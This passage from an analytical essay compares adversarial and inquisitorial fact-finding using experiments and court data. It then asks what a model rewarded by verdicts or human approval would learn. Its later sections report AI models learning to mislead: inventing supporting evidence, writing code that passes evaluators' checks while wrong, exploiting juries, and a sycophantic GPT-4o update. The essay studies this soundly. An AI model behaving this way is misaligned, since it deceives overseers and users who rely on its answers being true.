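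The mix of facts changed. The table shows the share of presented facts that favoured one of the two attorneys, called A here.

| Share of discovered facts favouring A | Both attorneys serve the court | Only A serves a client | Both serve clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

When both attorneys served the court, the judge received an accurate account of what they had found. When only one served a client, the account was biased towards that client. When both served clients, the account was accurate if the evidence was balanced, but made uneven evidence look more balanced than it was.

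The number of facts each side bought explains most of this last effect. Among students who served a client and believed that their opponent did too, those with weak evidence bought 27.5 facts on average, of which about 7 helped them. Those with strong evidence bought 17, of which about 13 helped them. If each side presented only its helpful facts, the weaker side would supply 7 of 20, or 35%, close to the 36% observed. If both sides had bought the same number, the weaker side would have supplied 25%, an accurate picture. The distortion therefore came from the weaker side's extra searching. Selective presentation did little damage by itself, because each side's omissions offset the other's.

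Whether that searching helps the judge depends on why the evidence was uneven. If the full set of facts is balanced and the first ones found happen to favour one side, more work by the other side gives the judge a more accurate view of the case. If three-quarters of all the facts favour one side, the same work makes the other side's case look stronger than it is. The judge sees a split of 36 to 64 in both situations. Diamond and Zeisel add that the students had only one case each, whereas a busy lawyer may neglect a weak case to work on one that can be won.

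Students serving a client were also slightly more candid when they believed that the other attorney served a client too. They presented slightly more facts that hurt their own side, though still very few. Lind and colleagues suspected that these students were so keen to win that they mistook some damaging facts for helpful ones. Diamond and Zeisel offer the simpler explanation that a lawyer who expects the other side to reveal an awkward fact does better to admit it first, as defence lawyers do when they ask their own clients about past convictions.

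### Spending money to convince a judge

Guerra, Maraki and colleagues (2022) tested the model of a trial as a contest in *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems*. In this model, the side that spends more wins unless the other side's head start makes up the difference. They had 234 students in Lausanne play doctors and patients. A doctor could pay to be careful, which cut the chance of harming the patient from 50% to 10%. A harmed patient sued for 100 points, and both sides secretly chose how much to spend on convincing a computerized judge. The party in the right had a head start of 20 points in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial one.

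The formula in the previous section predicts that a careful doctor will win 52% of trials with a head start of 20 and 74.5% with a head start of 70. Careful doctors won slightly more often than predicted in the inquisitorial version and more often than predicted in the adversarial one, though they still won more often with the larger head start. Careless doctors won about as often as predicted in the inquisitorial version and less often than predicted in the adversarial one.

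The adversarial version was more accurate than the theory allows because some people with bad cases fought less hard than the theory predicts. In theory, patients spend more when the doctor was careful, to overcome the doctor's head start. In the experiment, they spent about 13 points less when the doctor was careful than when the doctor was careless. Perhaps some were reluctant to press a claim against a doctor who had done nothing wrong. Doctors showed no such restraint, and spent about 26 points more when they had been careless than when they had been careful. The extra effort that Lind and colleagues saw on the weaker side appeared in this experiment among defendants but not among plaintiffs.

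Parties spent more than predicted in both versions of the game. Without a chance to settle, each party in the adversarial version spent an average of 53.1 points, compared with a predicted 40, so together they spent about 106 points fighting over 100 points. In the inquisitorial version, each spent 40.6, compared with a predicted 15. When the two sides had first tried and failed to settle, the averages rose to 74.6 in the adversarial version and 50.9 in the inquisitorial one. In the games without settlement, doctors were careful 56.0% of the time in the inquisitorial version and 44.6% in the adversarial one, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for what care had cost each doctor.

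Like the model it tested, the experiment can't show whether inquisitorial judges are more accurate, because the computer always gave the head start to the party in the right. It does show how the students reacted to that head start. They wasted less money when the judge relied more on her own findings, and they didn't spend enough to cancel her advantage.

### Experts who are free to lie

The law students could hide facts but not invent them, whereas the experts in *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) could make false statements to jurors. Game theory predicts that jurors have no reason to trust either of two experts who know the truth, want opposite decisions and can lie without penalty, because the dishonest expert can say anything the honest one would say to be believed. Contrary to this prediction, the competing experts in the experiment told the truth often enough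 for jurors to make better decisions.

However, *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) found that hearing competing experts was not enough by itself to make unsophisticated subjects decide as well as sophisticated ones.

Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari found competition less helpful. Their senders also knew the truth and wanted opposite decisions, but paid a cost for misreporting, as in Vaccari's model of the drug regulator. Decision-makers who heard from two senders did no better than those who heard from one, and competition left the senders worse off.

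The two findings may be compatible, because hearing two opposed experts can be better than deciding unaided but no better than hearing one expert whose bias is known. A judge who hears one biased expert can at least guess the direction of the exaggeration. If two reports contradict each other, she knows that somebody is misreporting, but not who. A second expert is worth adding only if he gives her some way to find out, such as a document, or a question that the first expert cannot answer.

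### A hidden fact and an opponent with a clue

Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, studied whether such a question gets asked. Their experiment corrected two of the faults that Damaska had found in the earlier work, because one party was actually in the right and the inquisitorial judge actually investigated. As Guerra and colleagues describe it, the party who deserved to lose, "Mr. Wrong", knew a fact that discredited his own case. The two parties controlled which facts came out in the adversarial version, but were only witnesses with a stake in the result in the inquisitorial one.

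The researchers then varied what the deserving party, "Mr. Right", knew. When only Mr. Wrong knew of the discrediting fact, the inquisitorial version revealed it more often and produced more accurate decisions. When Mr. Right had a clue about what the fact was, the adversarial version did better on both measures.

The used car from the first section shows how a clue might matter. Suppose a buyer sues the seller because the car keeps breaking down, and the seller is hiding a repair bill from a serious crash. A buyer with no reason to suspect a crash will probably ask about the engine and the service history, and the seller can answer every question truthfully without mentioning the bill. A buyer who has noticed fresh paint on one door will ask who painted it and why.

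Suppose the hidden fact concerns one of 20 topics and there is time to ask about five. Someone who picks topics at random will find it 25% of the time, and a clue that rules out half the topics raises the chance to 50%. By the same arithmetic, the two procedures should do equally well when nobody has a clue, but they did not. One possible reason is that a judge without a side asks about everything, while a party without a clue uses his questions to build his own case. When there is a clue, the party who holds it has the strongest motive to pursue it, but in the inquisitorial procedure he can only pass it on to a judge who knows he wants to win.

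In the drug-company example, competition worked once each company could test its rival's product, which amounts to full access to the evidence. Block and colleagues gave Mr. Right much less access, but that was still enough to reverse the ranking of the two procedures. An opponent helps when he knows where to look for evidence. If he doesn't, having him may be worse than letting the judge investigate for herself, because the judge in an adversarial procedure relies on him to find the evidence.

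Sometimes the discrediting fact never came out. Block and Parker (2004), in *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding*, examined these cases using part of the same data. Shin's theory predicts that adversarial judges will do better here if one party is better informed, because they can hold silence against the party who should have had proof. According to Guerra and colleagues, the data instead showed that inquisitorial judges were more accurate. In an earlier version, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) reported that the judges did not reason as Shin assumed. Adversarial judges were more inclined to divide the money equally.

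An equal division ignores useful information, even though it seems fair. In the numerical example used for Shin's theory, where the plaintiff is better at finding proof, both parties are silent in 40% of disputes, and the defendant is in the right in three-quarters of those. A judge who awards everything to the defendant whenever both are silent gives the money to the wrong party in a quarter of these disputes. A judge who splits it gives half of the money to the wrong party every time, which is twice as much on average. Splitting also benefits Mr. Wrong, who deserves nothing but can get half of the stake by keeping quiet. In the game of Jin, Luca and Martin, which had no courtroom and no second party, the receivers made much the same error. They too failed to draw the unfavourable conclusion that silence justified.

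### What students playing for small stakes can show

Some experiments measure what people think of a procedure instead of whether it gets the answer right. Thibaut and Walker found that students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred the adversarial way of presenting evidence. Diamond and Zeisel found this preference impressive in countries that use a different system, but doubted that college students represented adults in general. Thibaut and Walker did not treat the preference as proof of accuracy. As *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* explains, they later distinguished disputes about facts from conflicts of interest, and regarded the inquisitorial procedure as the one that prioritizes truth.

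Whether people think a procedure found the truth can also depend on who won. *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) reports an experiment in which litigants' views of how much truth and justice the adversarial system had produced depended heavily on the outcome, while their views of the inquisitorial system did not. Asking satisfied winners would therefore be a poor way to test whether an adversarial procedure found the truth.

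The experiments that do measure accuracy are best at showing cause and effect. When Block and colleagues changed what one party knew, the ranking of the procedures reversed. This is good evidence that the clue mattered, but much weaker evidence about the size of the effect in court. First-year law students buying facts from an experimenter have no witnesses to prepare or documents to misread, while experienced lawyers may spend months on a case and have a reputation to protect.

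The stakes were also tiny. In the Lausanne experiment, 1,000 points were worth 3.60 Swiss francs, and the students sued each other for 36 centimes. People probably lie less when so little is at stake. An expert who wouldn't lie for a few coins may do so to save a company, and in Vaccari's model parties lie in a wider range of cases as the value of winning rises.

Short games test people before they have learned how to play. The Lausanne students spent about 18 points less per trial in their second set of 20 rounds than in their first, and the receivers in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment needed repeated feedback to become suspicious of silence. When a developer trains a model on people's decisions, the model will probably get far more practice than the people. It may argue thousands of cases and learn the result of each one, while the person judging may have had no more practice than these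 students and may never learn which decisions were wrong.

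## How accurate are real courts, and how much depends on the lawyer?

Real courts' mistakes are hard to count. DNA tests occasionally show years later who was right, but those cases are too unusual to generalize much from. Researchers have instead compared the opinions of two people who heard the same trial, or studied the few convictions that lawyers keep re-examining for decades. To measure how much the lawyer changes the result, others have studied courts that assign lawyers by rota or at random.

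### Two opinions on the same case

In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American trial judges how they would have decided more than 3,500 jury trials. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the exercise with trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. The judges answered before the jury returned. When the jury reached a verdict, it matched the judge's in 80% of the older trials and 77% of the later ones. The table shows the later sample.

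| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge would have acquitted | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Trial judge would have convicted | 17.6% | 64.1% |

Much of the 77% agreement rate could be due to chance. Trial judges would have convicted in about 82% of these cases, and juries convicted in about 70%. Two people who convicted at those rates without hearing any evidence would still agree 62% of the time, because both would usually say "guilty".

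Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, showed how to get from agreement to accuracy without knowing a single correct verdict. Suppose that trial judge and jury are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently. With only two possible verdicts, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

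An agreement rate of 0.77 gives a p of about 0.87, and the older sample gives 0.89. On these figures, juries got at least one verdict in eight or nine wrong.

The equation also has a second solution, 0.13, in which trial judges and juries agree because they are usually wrong together. Agreement alone can't rule this out. Spencer takes the higher solution, which is more favorable to juries, and argues that the other assumptions probably favor juries too. For example, if trial judges are ten percentage points more accurate than juries, the estimate for juries falls to 82%.

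Shared mistakes also make courts look more accurate, because a judge and jury fooled by the same evidence count as agreeing. Suppose that a lying witness convinces both the trial judge and the jury in 10% of trials, and that in the rest each is right 85% of the time, independently. They would still agree in 77% of all trials, but juries would be right in only 76.5%. Comparing their verdicts is least likely to reveal the most convincing falsehoods, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know how far advocates mislead courts.

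A verdict can be "right" in the sense that it follows the law or in the sense that it matches what happened. A jury that acquits a guilty man because the prosecution couldn't prove its case is right only in the first sense. Spencer's ceiling applies to either.

### Which way juries err

Agreement rates don't show whether juries more often convict the innocent or acquit the guilty. To separate the two errors, Spencer used another part of the later survey, in which trial judges and jurors rated the strength of the evidence on a seven-point scale. The model treats each defendant's guilt as a hidden variable and estimates the error rates that best explain the combination of verdicts and ratings.

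It estimates a 25% chance that a jury convicts an innocent defendant and a 14% chance that it acquits a guilty one. About 28% of the defendants were innocent. Out of 1,000 defendants, juries would convict 70 of the 280 innocent people and acquit about 100 of the 720 guilty ones. Roughly one in ten convictions and one in three acquittals would be wrong. Trial judges would have convicted 37% of the innocent and acquitted only 2% of the guilty.

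These figures are uncertain. The standard error on the 0.25 is 0.07, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.11 to 0.39. The choice of model matters even more. When Spencer removed the direct link between a defendant's guilt and the ratings of the evidence, the estimate fell from 0.25 to 0.06. That version fitted the data significantly worse, which favours the higher figure but does not firmly establish it. The preferred model also assumes that the trial judge and jury err independently given the strength of the evidence, and a convincing liar would break that assumption too.

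The 290 trials also don't represent American courts as a whole. The researchers chose Los Angeles and Washington because of concerns about hung juries, and the Bronx because it was busy. The trial judges' answers were also hypothetical, so nobody's freedom depended on them. Spencer considers the estimates only a basis for further studies. They are still useful for working out what a reward based on verdicts might look like, but they shouldn't be taken to describe juries in general.

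### Death sentences under long scrutiny

Another approach is to study convictions that have been checked unusually carefully, such as those that led to death sentences. Defence lawyers, courts and governors all look harder for mistakes when someone faces execution. Death sentences make up less than 0.1% of American prison sentences, but they accounted for about 12% of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012.

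*Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) followed the 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004. Legal proceedings that began by the end of 2004 cleared 117 of them, or 1.6%. That share understates the errors, because many had arrived on death row only recently. Another 36% had moved to ordinary prison with a lesser sentence, after which the search for mistakes largely stopped. People no longer facing execution were exonerated at about an eighth of the rate of those who still were.

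The researchers corrected for this with survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. Suppose 100 people enter death row. Over ten years, courts clear two of them, then move 48 to ordinary prison. Over the next ten years, they clear one of the remaining 50. In total, courts have cleared 3% of the original 100. But anyone who stayed on death row had a 2% chance of exoneration in each decade, so if everyone had stayed, courts would have cleared about 4% (1 − 0.98 × 0.98).

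Applied to the real figures, the method gives an estimate that 4.1% would be exonerated after 21 years on death row, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8% to 5.2%. It assumes that the people who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who remained, which is doubtful because courts may hesitate to execute someone whose guilt is uncertain and reduce the sentence instead. If none of the executed would have been exonerated, but those with reduced sentences would have been exonerated at twice the average rate, the estimate rises to 4.4%. If a tenth of the exonerated were guilty, it falls to 3.7%. Gross and colleagues regard 4.1% as conservative, mainly because some innocent people never prove their innocence.

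The rate from Gross and colleagues is a share of convictions, so the comparable number from Spencer is the 10% of convictions that were wrong, not the 25% of innocent defendants whom juries convicted. The two rates needn't match, because Spencer's covers ordinary felonies in four courts, while theirs covers capital murder across the country, and they warn against extending it to other crimes. Their method also doesn't count guilty people who went free.

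Exonerations took about ten years on average. A system that gave its reward on the day of the verdict would have counted every one of these convictions as a success.

### The same charge with a different lawyer

If verdicts depended only on the facts, they would be the same whichever lawyer argued the case. It is hard to test whether they are, because clients choose lawyers and lawyers choose cases, so a lawyer with an excellent record may have had cases that were easy to win.

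Philadelphia's way of assigning lawyers unintentionally removed much of this problem. From April 1993, a clerk sent every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the public defender's office, and judges appointed private lawyers for the other four. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compared the outcomes for 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. The two groups had similar ages, neighbourhoods and criminal records, as expected if a defendant's place on a list decided which kind of lawyer they got.

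Some defendants changed lawyers after the initial assignment. Some families hired their own, and the public defender had to give up cases in which it had previously represented a witness. By the formal arraignment, the public defender represented 59.2% of the defendants originally assigned to it and 15.5% of the others. Comparing defendants by their eventual lawyer would bring back the problem of choice, so Anderson and Heaton used an instrumental-variable method: they compared defendants by original assignment, then scaled up the difference to account for these changes.

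Of the defendants assigned to the public defender, 19.5% received a life sentence, compared with 26.2% of the others, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. But the assignment changed who represented the defendant in only 43.7% of cases (59.2 − 15.5). If the assignment affected sentences only by changing the lawyer, having a public defender reduced the chance of a life sentence by 6.7 / 0.437, or about 15 percentage points. Adjusting for the charges and the defendant's background raises this to 16 points. The table shows the adjusted estimates.

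| Outcome | Average for those assigned private lawyers | Effect of having a public defender | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder conviction | 56.5% | −11 points | −19% |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | −16 points | −62% |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | −2.6 years | −24% |

The effect on murder convictions is the least certain of the three. Without the adjustments, it is only 5 points and could be due to chance. Even with them, it is not statistically significant after correcting for testing many outcomes at once, while the effects on life sentences and time in prison remain significant. Defendants' chance of being found guilty of at least one charge barely changed.

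Much of the benefit seems to have come from outside the courtroom. Clients of the public defender were 21 points more likely to plead guilty, and it seems they often pleaded to something less than murder. Public defenders were salaried, worked in pairs and had investigators to help them. The private lawyers received a flat fee for preparation, however much they did, and could earn as much again from five days of trial. The lawyers and judges Anderson and Heaton interviewed mostly blamed the private lawyers' worse results on poor preparation.

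If the 11-point estimate is correct, at least 11 in every 100 defendants would be convicted of murder with one kind of lawyer but not with the other. Each of them either committed murder or didn't, so one of the two results must be wrong. The error rates under the two kinds of lawyer therefore add up to at least 11%, and at least one of them must be 5.5% or higher. The data don't show whether the public defenders prevented wrongful murder convictions or helped murderers avoid correct ones.

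Other courts show smaller but similar effects. *Make or Buy?* (Shem-Tov) compared codefendants in San Francisco who had different kinds of lawyer, and found that public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22%. Results also vary between lawyers in the same office. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) studied 11,866 felony cases that the public defender's office in Las Vegas had assigned at random to 76 lawyers. Overall, 39% of clients went to jail or prison, but clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability were 14 percentage points less likely to do so than clients of one at the 10th. A lawyer with ten years' experience reduced the average time behind bars by 17% compared with a beginner.

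Experience may not be the reason, though. In *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026) used a rota of private lawyers for minor offences in Austin, Texas, and found that the better lawyers tended to have less experience. Moving from a lawyer at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised the chance of a dismissal by 6 percentage points, or 11%. A better lawyer helped Black defendants about twice as much as white ones, which the researchers link to legally ambiguous cases. It is therefore well established that the lawyer matters, at least in American criminal courts, but still rather unclear which skills make a lawyer better.

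### Experts who lean towards their client

Advocates also affect the evidence itself, sometimes without asking anyone to lie. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain sex offenders were. They let some believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. All the experts received the same files and scored the offenders with the same two standard instruments.

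Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an expert working for the prosecution would give the higher score in about 73% of random pairings with an expert working for the defence, compared with 50% if the client made no difference. The researchers assigned experts to sides at random, so the difference can't be due to lawyers picking sympathetic experts.

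This happens in real cases too. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked 206 forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death-penalty cases. Eighteen would work only for the defence, and they tended to be strongly opposed to capital punishment. None would work only for the prosecution. A lawyer can therefore benefit both from choosing experts who already agree and from their drift toward the lawyer's side after they are hired.

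Not all experts drift toward the side that hires them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that some of the experts in the experiment showed no bias. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany a summary of a child abuse case and told each participant that the defence, the victim's side or the court had hired them. Ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly across the three groups. But those working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the child than those working for the victim's side, and a structured method for comparing hypotheses did not help.

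In Emons and Fluet's model, a judge could correct for exaggeration by subtracting the amount she expected. This is much harder when experts drift by different amounts. If she subtracts the average drift from every score, she penalises neutral experts and still trusts the most partisan ones too much. The experts may not be able to help her, because those who drift can sincerely believe they are objective.

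### The cases that never reach a verdict

Estimates based on trials leave out most disputes. About 95% of American felony convictions come from negotiated guilty pleas, according to Gross and colleagues, and most civil cases settle. George Priest and Benjamin Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) explains why the remaining cases are unrepresentative.

Suppose a plaintiff is suing for $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $15,000. If both think the plaintiff has a 90% chance of winning, the plaintiff expects $75,000 from a trial after costs and the defendant expects to lose $105,000. Any settlement between those figures is better for both than a trial. They will only go to trial if the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning is more than 30 percentage points above the defendant's, because with a smaller gap they can both gain by settling and saving the combined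 $30,000 in costs. Such a wide disagreement is unlikely when the evidence is clear, and much more likely when the case is close and each side can honestly believe it will win.

In Priest and Klein's model, when both sides have the same amount at stake, the plaintiffs' success rate at trial tends towards 50% as the parties' estimates improve, whatever the law says. If a new rule favours plaintiffs, defendants settle the cases they now expect to lose, and a new set of close cases goes to court. A success rate of 50% therefore doesn't show that courts decide at random, and a change in the rate is a poor measure of whether they have become more accurate. Criminal trials fit the 50% prediction less well. Juries in the later sample convicted about 70% of the time, perhaps because prosecutors drop weak cases and care about their conviction rates.

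Courts are also least reliable in close cases. Kalven and Zeisel asked trial judges whether the evidence was clear. In the subset of those trials that Spencer cites, judge and jury agreed in 614 of 675 clear cases but only 307 of 516 close ones. With those rates, Spencer's formula puts jury accuracy at 95% at most in clear cases and 72% at most in close ones. If every case went to trial, courts would probably look more accurate than they do now. That doesn't mean the whole system is more accurate than its trials, because an innocent person may plead guilty to avoid the risk of a long sentence.

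Selection can also make an advocate look more persuasive than it is. Suppose a lawyer has five cases with an 80% chance of success each and five with a 20% chance each. If all ten go to trial, the lawyer wins half on average. If the lawyer settles the five weak ones, the average success rate at trial rises to 80%, even though the lawyer argues no better. Anderson and Heaton could not tell how much of the public defenders' advantage came from arguing well and how much from choosing which cases to try. A model rewarded for its success rate at trial could also improve by settling weak cases. That may be good for clients, but it is a different skill from finding out who is right.

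### What a model would learn from verdicts

On Spencer's figures, a model that worked for the prosecution and earned one point for every conviction would average 0.86 points when the defendant was guilty and 0.25 when the defendant was innocent. A model that worked for the defence and earned one point for every acquittal would average 0.75 for an innocent client and 0.14 for a guilty one. Both models would therefore average 0.61 points more when their side was right, which is a1 − a0 in the earlier reward formula. If juries never erred, the difference would be 1 point.

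As in the analysis by Rad and colleagues, random errors mainly slow learning down. Suppose the prosecuting model is choosing between two ways of selecting defendants. A quick review of the file picks a guilty person 70% of the time, and a careful one 80% of the time. With perfect verdicts, those would also be the conviction rates. With Spencer's error rates, they become about 68% and 74%. The careful review still earns more, but the difference shrinks from ten points to six. The model can make up for this with about three times as much data. It would need about 440 trials of each method, instead of about 150, for the difference to be twice as large as its typical sampling error.

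Anyone who knows the error rates can correct for them when estimating the share of defendants who are guilty. If that share is g, the conviction rate will be 0.25 + 0.61g, so a conviction rate of 69% implies that about 72% of defendants are guilty, even though nobody knows which ones.

Neither remedy works if the errors depend on what the advocate does. Suppose the model finds a way of choosing and presenting experts that gets 90% of guilty defendants convicted and 60% of innocent ones. Combined with the quick review, this method produces convictions in 81% of trials, compared with 74% for the careful review with ordinary presentation. Out of every 100 people prosecuted, the jury would convict 18 innocent people, compared with five under the careful review. More trials would only reinforce the model's use of the new method, because it wins more convictions.

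Such errors can also mislead a model that merely predicts verdicts, as Philadelphia's murder cases show. If Spencer's error rates, which come from other courts, applied there, a conviction rate of 56.5% with private lawyers would imply that 52% of those defendants were guilty. With public defenders the conviction rate would be 45.5%, implying that 34% were guilty. But the clerk's list had divided the defendants without regard to guilt, so the true shares should be about the same. A model that treated verdicts as the truth would learn to treat having a public defender as evidence of innocence.

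A model rewarded for winning would learn to do whatever makes public defenders successful. That could be good, since investigating thoroughly and advising a client to accept a reasonable plea are valuable skills. If poor preparation had been getting innocent people convicted, better preparation would make verdicts more accurate. But none of these studies of lawyers had data on who was guilty, so they can't show how much of a good lawyer's advantage comes from correcting mistakes and how much from causing them.

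Spencer's error rates also describe juries facing human lawyers. A model with far more practice might find weaknesses in juries that those lawyers never exploited, and the 0.25 error rate could rise. Better monitoring of how often trial judges and juries agree would not necessarily reveal the change, because an advocate who fooled both would increase their agreement. Spencer warns against using such a statistic to reward or punish anybody because that may corrupt it, and gives wartime body counts as an example.

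## What do models learn when the reward is a person's approval?

Courts decide cases too slowly to supply the number of decisions that training needs, but people can approve or reject a model's answer in minutes or seconds. Researchers can therefore compare the same model before and after training, which they can't do with juries. They can ask it questions whose answers they know and count how often people accept its mistakes.

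### Approval without accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran this test on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments). In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a contest problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, 34 on average.

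The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments about such stories. The other was more general and had learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this substitute because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests of their own. The substitute's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, close to the correlation between two people's judgements (0.63). Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's judgements.

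After the model was trained, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had the story in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on tests they wrote. All the judges earned more for judging correctly, and none knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

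Training hardly changed how often the models were correct. The table shows what happened to the people's judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | False-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

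We can estimate from the first two columns of figures how many of the extra approvals went to wrong answers. Approving one more wrong program adds a mistake, while approving one more right program removes one. In the programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points and mistakes by 14.4, so if correctness had stayed the same, nearly all the extra approvals would have gone to wrong programs. By the same arithmetic, approvals of the task-specific reading model's wrong answers rose by about 11 points, as a share of all answers, and approvals of its right answers fell by about 5.

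The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so carelessness doesn't explain this. Their comments and tests suggest that the trained model's errors were harder to spot. The original model often invented irrelevant evidence or argued for both answers in turn, and people noticed. The trained model invented evidence, including statistics, that supported its answer, and it kept to one line of argument. Its faulty programs were harder to follow and contained fewer of the errors that students checked for first. One passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but passed every test the student wrote. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

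Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen's model. One possible reason is that Wen's model had picked up habits that earned reward, without deliberate deception, as Egashira's model did with the word "python".

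In a further run, the researchers rewarded correctness instead of predicted approval. Accuracy rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-approval rate grew much less than before. In the reading task, the model wasn't rewarded for explaining its answers well, and people often marked them "unsure", which is also a drawback because a correct answer isn't much use to someone who can't tell that it is correct.

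### What the reward model could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a more mundane explanation for the reading results. The training code cut the stories to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. Another AI model, GPT-4o, compared the full and shortened versions and judged that about 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the question.

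The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but no part of the story, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, each of their models gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. One would expect this from a model that usually couldn't find the answer and was rewarded for its argument.

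Readers of the original paper had little way of knowing this. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the inputs for the model being trained, which did see part of it.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also made the model reason before it answered and rewrote the reward model's instructions to describe a system that marked quotations as verified only if they matched the story word for word. Accuracy now rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

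To find out which change mattered, they kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the large gain required the full story. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though the facts were still missing. This is hard to reconcile with their summary, where they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. The newer model or the new instructions must have made some difference, but they did not test the two separately.

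Another result doesn't quite fit their explanation. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, accuracy rose in the reading task as well. If the stories were just as short in that run, the model must have found useful clues in the text that remained.

The re-examination has other limits, which its authors acknowledge. They repaired only one of the three set-ups and asked no people to judge the results. They didn't rerun the task-specific reading version, although its reward model had the same blind spot. They also didn't rerun the programming task, where the code had cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code, which would partly explain why the students found the programs hard to follow.

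The original team replied that they had deliberately given the reward model its flaws, to imitate people who lack the time to check a long article, as in earlier experiments on debate. They considered the deception unintended because they had not instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly. They also pointed out that common training software shortens texts, and that many companies can't afford the computing power to train on long ones. They accepted that people could disagree about which deception counts as intended.

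This reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model in training. Reviewers do approve reports without opening the sources, so a reward model that never sees the story imitates a hurried reviewer fairly well. But the judges in the earlier debate experiments had help that this reward model lacked, such as an opposing argument or a tool for checking quotations. And if the model in training isn't given enough information to answer most of the questions, it can seldom choose between a correct answer and a convincing one, so the experiment can't show which it learns to give.

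The formula from the first section still applies despite the dispute. A judge who can't see the facts accepts equally plausible answers at the same rate whether they are right or wrong, so the reward can favour only plausibility. In the corrected experiment, the reward model could compare the answer with the story, and the same kind of training improved accuracy.

The dispute also doesn't overturn the human results. The missing text may explain why the model learned to be convincing, but the freelancers had the whole story to read and still approved far more wrong answers after the model was trained. Chandna and colleagues think the faults probably inflated the effect, though they don't doubt that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. They distinguish paid raters from ordinary users, and consider the danger already demonstrated when the ratings come from users.

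### Training on users' ratings

A user who presses the thumbs-up button is mostly reporting that they liked the reply, whereas a paid rater can earn a bonus for being right. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering people at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

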